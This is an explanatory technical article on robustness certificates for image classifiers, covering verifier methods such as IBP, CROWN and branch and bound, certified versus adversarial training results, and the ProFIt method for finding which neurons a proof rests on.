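# Formally verified neural networks whose proofs rest on spurious input features

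## What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that an image classifier gives the correct class for every image within a stated distance of a given image. People want such proofs because neural networks that do well on ordinary images can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. Testing cannot rule this out because it covers only the images that somebody tried. A *verifier* is a program that tries to produce the proof.

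A verifier can prove, for each of two networks that correctly classify the same handwritten digit, that no small change to the pixels alters the answer. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) examined proofs of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale digit images. For networks with ordinary training, the most important part of the proof responded to the blank background as well as to the strokes of the digit. For networks trained to be provably robust, it responded little to the background. The certificates don't show this difference, because they establish only that each network's answer stays the same under small pixel changes.

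### The property

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of pixel values (784 of them for an MNIST digit) and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants. Every layer but the last then applies a nonlinear function to each result, usually ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number in a layer's output comes from one *neuron*.

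The *perturbation radius* ε is the most that each pixel may change. The *L∞ ball* around the original image x₀ is the set of all images x within that limit, so |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. This ball is shaped like a box because each pixel can change independently. Banerjee and colleagues use ε = 0.02 when they compare ordinary and robust MNIST networks, which is about five of 255 grey levels on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Even at this small radius, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners and contains infinitely many images.

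The *margin* against a rival class k is the correct class y's score minus the rival's score, f_y(x) − f_k(x). Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) call a network robust at x₀ if every margin stays above zero on the whole ball (*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*). Banerjee and colleagues also accept a margin of exactly zero, so the two definitions differ only when the correct class ties with a rival.

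A verifier receives this as a *property*, which pairs an input region (here the ball) with an output condition (here that no rival outscores the correct class). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the same problem as a search for an input in the region whose output is unsafe. The property holds exactly when no such counterexample exists.

### From pixels to a bound

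The verifier can compute a provable lower bound on the margin for each rival instead of the exact minimum. If none of these bounds is negative, the proof is complete.

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) is the least computationally demanding way to get a robustness certificate. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives an example small enough to work out by hand, the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs anywhere in [−1, 1].

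- The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2].
- ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves [0, 2].
- Subtracting that from 2 gives [0, 2] again.

So y ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs in the square. If y were a margin, that would be the whole proof.

IBP is exact here, but it usually isn't. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show why with two neurons, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, whose inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The neurons' sum is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. IBP puts each neuron in [−2, 2] and treats them as independent, so it misses that x₂ cancels and concludes that the sum lies in [−4, 4]. Suppose the margin is 3 plus this sum. The margin never drops below 1, so the property is true, but IBP's lower bound is −1, so IBP can't prove it. The excess width of the bounds can grow exponentially with depth.

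*Linear relaxation* fixes much of this. The verifier bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input, so that terms like x₂ can still cancel later. Matrix multiplication is already linear, but the ReLU has to be approximated because its graph has a bend. When a neuron's input t can be anywhere in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, the verifier bounds the ReLU between an upper line, u(t − l)/(u − l), and a lower line, λt, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. It then treats everything between the lines as possible, including values the network never produces.

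The methods differ mostly in how they draw those lines. A small case, adapted from one of the constructions of Troxell and colleagues, separates them. Let s range over [−1, 1] and let the margin be ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s). ReLU never decreases, so this margin is never negative and the property is true. Here is what each method can prove:

| Method | How it treats the ReLU | Lower bound on the margin |
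|---|---|---|
| IBP | plain intervals | −1 |
| CROWN | lower slope from a fixed rule | −0.5 |
| DeepZ | upper and lower lines parallel | −0.375 |
| α-CROWN | searches for the best lower slope | −0.25 |
| Branch and bound | splits into cases | 0 |

DeepZ produced the proofs in the first version of the central study, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), and α-CROWN produced most of those in the 2024 version. On this example, α-CROWN arrives at a slope of 0.5, which gives the tightest bound possible with any single choice of lines, but that bound is still looser than the true one.

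*Branch and bound* proves the rest by splitting the problem into cases. If s is at least 0, ReLU(s) is s and the margin is exactly 0.5. If s is negative, ReLU(s) is 0 and the margin is ReLU(s + 0.5), which cannot be negative. Each case is easy to prove, and together they cover every possible value of s. The verifier α,β-CROWN does this on a large scale. It computes a bound, and if the bound is inconclusive, it splits on the sign of a neuron's input or cuts the input box into smaller boxes, then bounds each piece. The β stands for extra variables that include each split's condition, such as "s is negative", in the bound calculation. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

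### Sound, incomplete, complete

All of these methods are *sound*: they never prove a false property, because every approximation includes all the values the network can produce, and possibly more. IBP, DeepZ, CROWN and α-CROWN are also *incomplete*, so they can fail to prove a true property, as the −0.25 above shows. The result is then "unknown", which does not mean "not robust". A *complete* verifier can prove every true property, given enough time.

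Deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and branch and bound can need a number of cases exponential in the size of the network. Verifiers therefore run under time limits and can still return "unknown" when they time out. Mao and colleagues report a rather extreme example. They trained an MNIST network on the worst perturbed images an attack could find (adversarial training), and at ε = 0.1 it still classified 98.97% of test images correctly under strong attacks. A state-of-the-art branch-and-bound verifier then spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none. The network may well be robust on nearly all of them, but nobody has a proof.

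Soundness is also a claim about the method on paper, whereas the verifier is a program that rounds its arithmetic. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that break a property on one machine but not on another. One benchmark in the competition consists of 50 false properties, each with a well-hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT and CORA wrongly reported 12 and 18 of the properties as proved. The α,β-CROWN team designed that benchmark, so its perfect score is less impressive. Troxell and colleagues tested popular verifiers on cases whose answers they had worked out in advance, and found problems with numerical tolerances and a bug. Certificates still have value, and the organisers counted no wrong answers among α,β-CROWN's 2,575 in the main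 track of the 2025 competition, but these failures are a reason to ask which program produced a given proof.

### How far verifiers reach

α,β-CROWN won the yearly competition every time from 2021 to 2025, as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes, so its results are a fair guide to what is feasible. The largest network in the 2025 round was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its properties and proved 17. That number flatters the field a little, because some of those properties let only a single pixel change.

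Changes across a whole image on mid-sized networks are a harder test. On networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes), α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 properties, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had already removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) runs the same verifier on image classifiers of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

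Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, remain difficult to verify. The competition's two vision transformers were deliberately cut down to two and three layers, and α,β-CROWN proved 125 of their 200 properties at ε = 1/255. In *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds per trial on small attention blocks, which are single components of a transformer. Memory is also a limit, because standard implementations must fit the network's weights and the coefficients of all those lines onto one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin try to loosen this constraint.

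Verifiers can comfortably handle MNIST networks and small networks for CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of colour photographs. The question about the background arises for exactly the networks that can be verified.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one input, one radius and one network, so it gives no guarantee for another image, a larger radius, or the same network after more training. Researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at a given radius. This figure summarizes separate certificates and gives no guarantee about images outside the test set.

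A robustness certificate also does not show which parts of the image the network uses, because its output condition concerns only the scores. For example, an image might have two pixels, one in a pen stroke with value x₁ = 1 and one in the blank background with value x₂ = 0. Network A computes the margin 2x₁ − 1, and network B computes 1 − 2x₂. With ε = 0.1, the lowest margin is 0.8 for both, so they get the same certificate. If the stroke is erased, both pixels are 0. Network A's margin drops to −1 and its answer changes, but network B's margin is still 1, so it reports the same digit even though the stroke is gone. Neither certificate covers the erased image, which lies at distance 1 from the original, far outside the certified radius of 0.1.

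Real networks depend on thousands of features, some meaningful and some spurious, and the number of images proven robust doesn't show which features the proofs rest on. At ε = 0.02, Banerjee and colleagues proved robustness on 459 of 500 MNIST images for a network with ordinary training and on 482 for one with certified training, which trains on proven bounds. By that count, the two networks are nearly equal. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's goal as comparing methods for scalability and speed, and the competition doesn't assess which features the proofs rest on either.

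The proof does contain information about which input features it relies on. To reach its bound, the verifier computes an interval for every neuron along the way, and those intervals respond more to some pixels than to others. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a proof about an ordinary program typically contains statements a person can read about what the program does, such as that a quantity shrinks on every pass through a loop, whereas the proof for a neural network is a high-dimensional shape over thousands of neurons.

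### Two meanings of "spurious"

Banerjee and colleagues call a pixel a *spurious input feature* if it belongs to the background of the image, not the object. This definition is based on location, so it needs no knowledge of the training data, and it is easy to apply to a digit on a blank field.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "spurious" usually refers to a *spurious correlation*, in which an irrelevant feature is linked to the class in the training data but the link may fail in other data. If nearly every boat in a set of photographs is on water, a network can score well by detecting water, but it will then do badly on boats in a car park.

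The two often coincide, as they do with the water, but either can occur without the other. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly by two gaps on its left side. The pixels in those gaps are blank, so they count as background and hence as spurious under the definition by location, yet a careful person would check them too. Evidence that a proof depends on background pixels is therefore not yet evidence that the network relies on something that will fail. A correlation that will fail can also involve the object itself. If every 7 in the training data came from someone with a thick pen, the misleading feature would consist entirely of stroke pixels.

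## Standard, adversarial, certified and combined training

Banerjee and colleagues compare proofs for networks trained in four ways: standard training, adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), certified training with CROWN-IBP, and combined training with COLT. All four methods can train the same architecture on the same images, but they differ in the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small.

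### The loss and its worst case

The usual loss for an image x is the cross-entropy,

L(x) = log(1 + Σₖ exp(−mₖ(x))),

where mₖ(x) is the margin against rival class k. If every margin is large and positive, the loss is close to 0. A negative margin makes it large. In one training step, a program takes a small batch of images, computes their average loss, works out how each weight in the network affects it (the gradient), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Standard training computes the loss at the original images only, so nothing in it controls what happens nearby.

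Robust training instead minimizes the worst-case loss L*(x₀), the highest value of L(x) anywhere in the L∞ ball around the image. For a single-layer classifier, this loss has an exact formula. The margin is m(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, and an attacker lowers it most by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so the lowest margin is m(x₀) − ε Σ|wᵢ|. A blank pixel has the value 0, so its weight doesn't affect the original margin or the standard training loss on that image, but it still lowers the worst-case margin by ε|wᵢ|.

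For deeper networks, computing L* exactly is as hard as verification. The practical methods replace it with something cheaper that lies below or above it:

loss at an attack point ≤ L*(x₀) ≤ loss computed from proven bounds.

The worst-case loss can be higher than the loss at the original input. For example, let the margin over a single rival class be ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), with s anywhere in [−1, 1]. At the original input, s = 0, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The margin's true minimum is 0, which gives a worst-case loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

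### Adversarial training

PGD starts from a random point in the ball. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the ball, and repeats. The weight update then uses the loss at the point where the search stopped. Each update changes the weights, so the next update needs a new attack.

The attack point is inside the ball, so its loss can't exceed the worst case, but it can be much lower. In the example, the margin is 0.5 for every s above 0, so the gradient there is zero. Half of all random starts fall in this region, and an attack that starts there never moves, so training uses a loss of 0.47 when the true worst case is 0.69.

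Adversarial training also doesn't make a network easy to prove robust. Networks trained on violating examples still can't be proved safe in most cases, according to *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025).

### Certified training

Certified training runs the verifier during training. With IBP, each step passes the whole ball through the network as intervals. The lower bound on the margin against rival k is the lowest score in the correct class's interval minus the highest score in k's. The IBP loss is the cross-entropy formula with these lower bounds in place of the margins. The bounds are functions of the weights, so the update can tighten them directly. If the loss for an image is below log 2, every lower bound is positive, which proves the image robust for the current weights.

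Mao and colleagues raise ε gradually from 0 to its target and then continue training there, because starting at the target would make the bounds very loose. They also scale the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer.

In the example, IBP's lower bound on the margin is −1, which gives a loss of 1.31, almost twice the true worst-case loss. Training would still change the weights to reduce this loss, even though the property already holds. A network trained with IBP therefore has to be robust in a way that interval arithmetic can confirm, which is a much stricter requirement than robustness alone.

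CROWN-IBP reduces the excess. It uses IBP for the intervals of the hidden neurons, then computes the final margins with linear bounds traced back to the input. In the example, this gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin and a loss of 0.97. The original version takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so Mao and colleagues use a later version that bounds the loss directly instead of every class's margin.

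*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), an early work on certified training, minimised the worst-case loss over a fairly tight convex set containing all the activations that a perturbation could produce. Plain intervals give the loosest bounds, yet they often train better networks than tighter relaxations. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump and bend more as the weights change, so small gradient steps work badly. According to Singh and colleagues, an imprecise verifier constrains the network so strongly that accuracy suffers, while a precise one can make the optimisation too complicated to solve.

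### Combined training

An attack gives a loss that is too low and IBP gives one that is too high, so a value in between can be closer to the truth than either. *MTL-IBP* takes this literally. Each step runs a PGD attack, computes the IBP loss over the whole ball, and trains on

(1 − τ) · L_PGD + τ · L_IBP,

with a fixed τ between 0 and 1. In the example, a stuck attack gives 0.47 and IBP gives 1.31, and τ = 0.26 yields 0.69, the true worst case. The errors cancel because they have opposite signs. The cancellation is only partial in practice, since the size of both errors varies from image to image and changes during training, and nobody knows the right τ for each case. Researchers choose one τ by trial.

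*SABR* gets a similar effect with a single computation. It runs an attack, draws a small box of radius λε around the point it finds, and applies IBP to that box only. If the small box would extend outside the original ball, SABR first moves the box's centre inwards. If the attack in the example gets stuck at s = 0.5 and λ is 0.25, the box is [0.25, 0.75]. IBP puts the first ReLU in [0.75, 1.25] and the second in [0.25, 0.75], which gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin. The true margin is 0.5 everywhere in the small box, but because IBP is loose, its bound matches the minimum over the whole ball, which the attack missed.

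*TAPS* divides the network instead of the input. It uses IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest.

These mixed losses are not proven bounds on the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP uses an attack radius larger than ε, so the attack's loss can exceed the worst-case loss within ε. This does not weaken the certificates, because a separate, sound verifier produces them after training.

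COLT, the combined method in the central study, is older and works differently. Balunovic and Vechev, in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced it in 2020 as a contest between a verifier, which encloses everything the network might do in a convex region, and an adversary, which looks inside that region for points where the proof fails. Training goes through the network one layer at a time:

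1. The first stage is ordinary adversarial training, with the attack on the pixels.
2. The verifier then passes the ball through the first layer. The result is a region of hidden values that contains everything the layer can produce, and usually more.
3. Training freezes the first layer. The adversary searches the region for the hidden values with the highest loss, and the later layers train on those.
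4. The same procedure moves one layer deeper, with all earlier layers frozen.

*Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) adopts this layerwise training and represents the region as all points a + Ae, where a is the region's centre, A is a matrix, and each entry of e lies between −1 and 1. The adversary can therefore search over e much as PGD searches over pixels.

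The search may miss the worst point in the region, so the loss can underestimate the region's worst-case loss. That worst-case loss is itself an overestimate, because the region is too large. In the example, the region after the two ReLUs includes the point where the first neuron is −0.375 and the second is 0, which gives a margin of −0.375 and a loss of 0.90. No input can produce this point, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, but it prevents the verifier from finding a proof. Training on such points targets the places where verification fails.

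*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that in this scheme, strong hidden-layer attacks are easy to find when the region is loose, but training against them doesn't guarantee a tighter region. COLT relies on additional penalty terms for that. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Balunovic and Vechev still reached 78.4% accuracy on unmodified images and 60.5% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best competing work at the time. Certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, according to the code page of SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020).

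### What robustness costs in accuracy

Comparisons between these methods were unreliable for years because researchers used different verifiers and time limits, and tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals. Mao and colleagues therefore built CTBENCH, a library in which they tuned every method and used each one to train the same seven-layer convolutional network. They did not include COLT. Each cell below gives three percentages of test images: *natural accuracy* (correct when unmodified), certified accuracy, and *adversarial accuracy* (still correct under strong attacks).

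| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47 / ≈0 / 98.97 | 99.43 / ≈0 / 93.83 | 88.67 / ≈0 / 72.41 | 78.71 / ≈0 / 35.93 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 / 98.27 | 98.54 / 93.80 / 94.30 | 67.49 / 55.99 / 56.10 | 48.51 / 35.28 / 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 / 98.23 | 98.48 / 93.90 / 94.29 | 67.60 / 57.11 / 57.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 / 32.77 |
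| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 / 98.47 | 98.66 / 93.68 / 94.46 | 77.86 / 63.61 / 65.56 | 52.71 / 35.34 / 36.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 / 98.44 | 98.74 / 93.90 / 94.55 | 78.82 / 64.41 / 67.69 | 54.28 / 35.41 / 36.02 |

Standard training of the same network reaches a natural accuracy of 99.50% on MNIST and 91.27% on CIFAR-10.

The share of images on which a network is robust lies between its certified and its adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that range is 55.99% to 56.10% for IBP, a little over three points wide for MTL-IBP, and roughly 0 to 72.41% for PGD. The PGD network could therefore be the most robust of them all or the least.

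On MNIST at ε = 0.1, training for provability lowers natural accuracy by less than one point with every method. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, natural accuracy is about 10 points lower with MTL-IBP than with PGD, and 21 points lower with IBP. At 8/255, networks trained with IBP or CROWN-IBP misclassify more than half of the unmodified test images.

The combined methods clearly beat IBP at 2/255, where MTL-IBP leads by 8.4 points of certified accuracy. Their lead nearly vanishes at the larger radii. Part of the lead in earlier papers came from neglected baselines. Mao and colleagues corrected faulty code, gave every method a fair training schedule and the same verifier, and tuned the settings. These changes raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from the published 52.85% to 55.99%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, earlier figures implied that IBP left about 8% more images uncertified than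 the best newer method. Under equal conditions, the difference is about 2.5%.

In the table, certified training with SABR (36.11%) also matches adversarial training with PGD (35.93%) under attack at 8/255, but only because that PGD result is a weak baseline. EDAC, a stronger variant of adversarial training in the same benchmark, reaches 42.48%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 41.62% for a PGD network with the same general architecture.

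Each "≈0" entry rests on only ten images, none of which the verifier certified within its 1,000-second limit. This is weak evidence for a rate near zero, because even if a quarter of all images were certifiable, ten random images would all fail about 6% of the time. De Palma ran a larger check on similar PGD networks, using the first 500 test images and up to 600 seconds each. It certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255, which supports the "≈0" entries there. The results agree less well on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Mao and colleagues also report ≈0 at ε = 1/255, but De Palma certified 17.4% for a PGD network at that radius. The two used different verifiers and trained their networks separately, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

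The number of images with proofs also depends heavily on the radius. The central study's standard MNIST network had no robust training, yet most of its images had proofs at ε = 0.02, a fifth of the smallest MNIST radius in the table. Proofs can be compared across all four kinds of training only at radii where the networks that are harder to verify also have proofs.

### Results from 2026

Two methods from 2026 improve on these figures through *distillation*, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is a PGD network, which is accurate but hard to certify, and the student has the same architecture.

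De Palma's CC-Dist builds on a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the attack and IBP margins before computing the loss, instead of mixing two losses. CC-Dist adds a penalty when the student's last hidden layer differs from the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which keeps MTL-IBP's form but replaces the attack term. The new term trains the student to match, on an attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unmodified image. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin, whereas this target is finite, which Melis and colleagues suggest makes the loss smoother.

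| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 (natural / certified) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 (natural / certified) |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, from CTBENCH | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison, but its lead is small. In a second experiment, they measured its certified accuracy at 2/255 as 65.20% instead of 65.08%. CC-Dist's certified accuracy at that radius is about half a point lower, but its natural accuracy is more than two points higher, so the choice between them depends on which matters more. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, they certified only 59.80%. They acknowledge that more tuning might close the gap, and De Palma's average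 of 64.43% over six runs suggests that it would. Since COLT in 2020, the best certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by less than five points.

SortNet, the exception at 8/255, doesn't use ReLUs. Its architecture guarantees that changing every pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, so a large enough margin between the top two scores on the original image proves that no such change can alter the prediction. This approach works well at 8/255 but poorly at 2/255.

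The accuracy a method loses depends largely on the weight of its IBP term. Melis and colleagues varied this weight between 0.05 and 0.0005 for AD-CERT on TinyImageNet. Natural and adversarial accuracy rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but dropped sharply once the IBP term was too weak to keep the network provable. These weights are far below the 0.26 of the two-neuron example, which makes sense because IBP's excess can grow exponentially with depth.

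Networks trained for provable robustness still lose accuracy on unmodified images, even with distillation. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, one of De Palma's PGD teachers classified 78.16% of unmodified images correctly, while its CC-Dist student classified 55.13%. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at a radius of only 1/255, the teacher classified 40.30% correctly and the student 28.17%. CC-Dist's average certified accuracy there was 14.12%.

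## Finding the parts of a proof that carry it

The intervals in a robustness proof cover thousands of neurons, too many for a person to interpret one by one. Banerjee and colleagues wrote an algorithm, ProFIt (Proof Interpretation Technique), that cuts the last part of the proof down to few enough neurons to trace each one back to the pixels. They published it in January 2023 under an earlier name, SuPFEx (Sufficient Proof Feature Extraction).

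### Proof features

ProFIt works on the last hidden layer, directly before the class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs plus a constant, so the margin over a rival class is one too:

margin = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_d x_d.

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, xᵢ is the output of neuron i, and b is a constant, the bias. The weight cᵢ is neuron i's weight on the correct class minus its weight on the rival. Banerjee and colleagues write it as CᵀW[:, i], where W[:, i] is neuron i's column of the final weight matrix and C is a vector that subtracts the rival class's entry from the correct class's. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a neuron with a positive cᵢ can only raise the margin and one with a negative cᵢ can only lower it.

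The *proof feature* of neuron i is the interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] that the verifier computes for xᵢ over the whole L∞ ball. Verifiers such as DeepZ work with a more complicated shape that also records how the neurons vary together, and projecting that shape onto each neuron separately gives the proof features.

The idea of stopping at the last hidden layer comes from research on single predictions. It treats the network up to that layer as a feature extractor and the final layer as a simple sum of those features. Wong, Santurkar and Madry found in 2021 that ten or fewer features were enough to preserve the accuracy of state-of-the-art networks. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a similarly small set of features that would work for a whole ball of images.

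To *prune* a proof feature, ProFIt sets all the weights leaving its neuron to 0, so the scores no longer depend on it. A set of proof features is *sufficient* if it is non-empty and the verifier can still prove the property after ProFIt prunes all the others. Without the non-empty requirement, the smallest sufficient set for a network with a positive bias b would be the empty set, which explains nothing.

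The formulas cover one competing class. An MNIST digit has nine, so a set is sufficient for the full property only if all nine lower bounds stay non-negative. The paper doesn't specify how to combine the nine rankings into one.

### Ranking the neurons

A layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, so ProFIt can't try them all. It ranks the neurons instead.

Let Λ(S) be the verifier's lower bound on the margin when only the neurons in S remain. A natural measure of how much neuron i matters within S is the change in this bound when it goes, |Λ(S) − Λ(S without i)|. But that number depends on S. Banerjee and colleagues therefore define a neuron's importance as the largest such change over all sufficient sets that contain it. There can be exponentially many of those sets, so they replace this importance with an upper bound that is easy to compute, the *priority*:

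Pᵢ = |cᵢ| · max(|lᵢ|, |uᵢ|).

Pruning neuron i changes the margin at any given point by exactly cᵢxᵢ, and since xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the size of that change is at most Pᵢ. Because this limit holds at every point, the minimum margin also changes by at most Pᵢ. The limit doesn't depend on which other neurons are present, so the same Pᵢ applies to every set S. By the same reasoning, pruning several neurons together changes the bound by at most the sum of their priorities.

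The role of the priority ranking changed between versions of the paper. In the 2023 workshop version, Banerjee and colleagues argued that a smallest sufficient set contains exactly the essential features, and they used the ranking only to search for such a set. By 2024 they had dropped this argument, because a small sufficient set can still leave out neurons with a large effect. They made importance a separate requirement, which can conflict with keeping the set small.

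### The halving search

ProFIt then looks for a place to cut the ranked list.

1. The verifier runs once on the whole network and computes the intervals. ProFIt works out the priorities from them. Neurons with priority 0 can go at once.
2. All remaining neurons start out as candidates, and the list of kept neurons starts out empty.
3. ProFIt provisionally prunes the lower-ranked half of the candidates, and the verifier checks the property using the kept neurons and the upper half.
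4. If the proof succeeds, the lower half is gone for good and the upper half becomes the new list of candidates.
5. If the proof fails, the upper half joins the kept neurons and the lower half becomes the new list of candidates.
6. The search repeats steps 3 to 5 until one candidate is left, which stays.

(The published pseudocode asks for half of the candidates even when there is only one, so an implementation needs a rule for the last step. Keeping the candidate is right, because the set without it is either empty or has already failed a check.)

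Each check halves the number of candidates, so a layer of d neurons needs at most ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 checks. For 1,000 neurons that is at most 11 checks, whereas pruning one neuron at a time could take 1,000.

Here is a layer with four neurons, one rival class and a bias of −0.2.

| Neuron | Weight on the margin | Interval | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | [1, 1.5] | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
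| 3 | 0.5 | [0, 1] | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | [0, 2] | 0.2 |

The margin is lowest when neurons 1, 3 and 4 are at the bottom of their intervals and neuron 2 is at the top. The margin is then 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the property holds. ProFIt first prunes neurons 3 and 4, which contributed nothing to the worst case, so the bound stays at 1.3. Then it prunes neuron 2, which could only lower the margin, so the bound rises to 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The remaining neuron, neuron 1, is sufficient on its own.

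Banerjee and colleagues prove two theorems about the search. One is that the result is always sufficient. At the start, the kept neurons and the candidates together make up the whole layer, which the verifier has already used to prove the property. The search removes neurons only after the verifier has proved the property without them, so the two lists together remain sufficient.

The other theorem limits the size of the result to d − z − ⌊Λ/P_max⌋, where z is the number of neurons with priority 0, Λ is the bound for the whole network and P_max is the highest priority. In the example, Λ/P_max is 1.3/3, which rounds down to 0, so the limit is four neurons. The argument behind the formula is more useful. The three lowest priorities add up to 1.2, which is less than 1.3, so pruning those three neurons together can't push the bound below 0.1. This shows, without any check, that neuron 1 is sufficient.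 The formula is loose on real networks too. In the January 2023 version, the limit for a PGD-trained MNIST network with 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer averaged 218.02, while the search returned 5.57 neurons on average.

The checks take little computation because pruning changes only the final layer. Reusing an old proof after a network has changed is known as *incremental verification*, and in general it is difficult. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) dealt with updates such as rounding the weights, which alter every layer. Its tool stores the tree of cases from the original branch-and-bound proof, drops the splits that achieved little and starts the new proof from the rest. In the paper's worked example, this cuts bound computations from nine to three, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers it made verification 2.4 times faster on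 average. ProFIt's task is much easier because pruning leaves every interval up to the last hidden layer valid. For a network with l layers, an incremental check with DeepZ or CROWN takes about 1/l as much computation as a full run in the worst case.

### Large effect is not the same as support

The ranking goes wrong for a different set of four neurons. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 each have weight 1 and always output 1. Neuron 4 has weight −1 and outputs a value from 0 to 2. The bias is −0.5, so the lower bound is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the property holds.

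The priorities of neurons 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so neuron 4 ranks first, although it is the only neuron that counts against the correct class. ProFIt's first check uses neurons 4 and 1 and gets 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the proof fails and both neurons stay. The next check adds neuron 2 and gets −0.5, which fails again. Only neuron 3 is left, and it stays too, so the search returns all four neurons. Any one of neurons 1, 2 and 3 is sufficient alone, because each gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

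The set of features ProFIt returns is sufficient for the proof but may not be the smallest such set, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. This is partly because the priority takes an absolute value, which discards the sign of cᵢ, and partly because the search only removes neurons from the bottom of the ranking. It never removes the top-ranked neuron, regardless of that neuron's effect on the proof. The "top proof feature" is therefore the feature with the largest possible effect on the margin, in either direction. Most of the study's pixel maps show only the top feature, so some of them could show what counts against the digit. The study doesn't report how often the top neuron has a negative weight.

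If the verifier used plain intervals in the last step, there would be a simple remedy. Each neuron would make a fixed contribution to the worst case, here 1, 1, 1 and −2, and the bound would be their sum plus the bias. Adding neurons in decreasing order of contribution until the bound is no longer negative would then give a smallest sufficient set. DeepZ and α-CROWN also track how neurons vary together, so with them the contributions don't simply add up, and this method is no longer guaranteed to find a smallest set.

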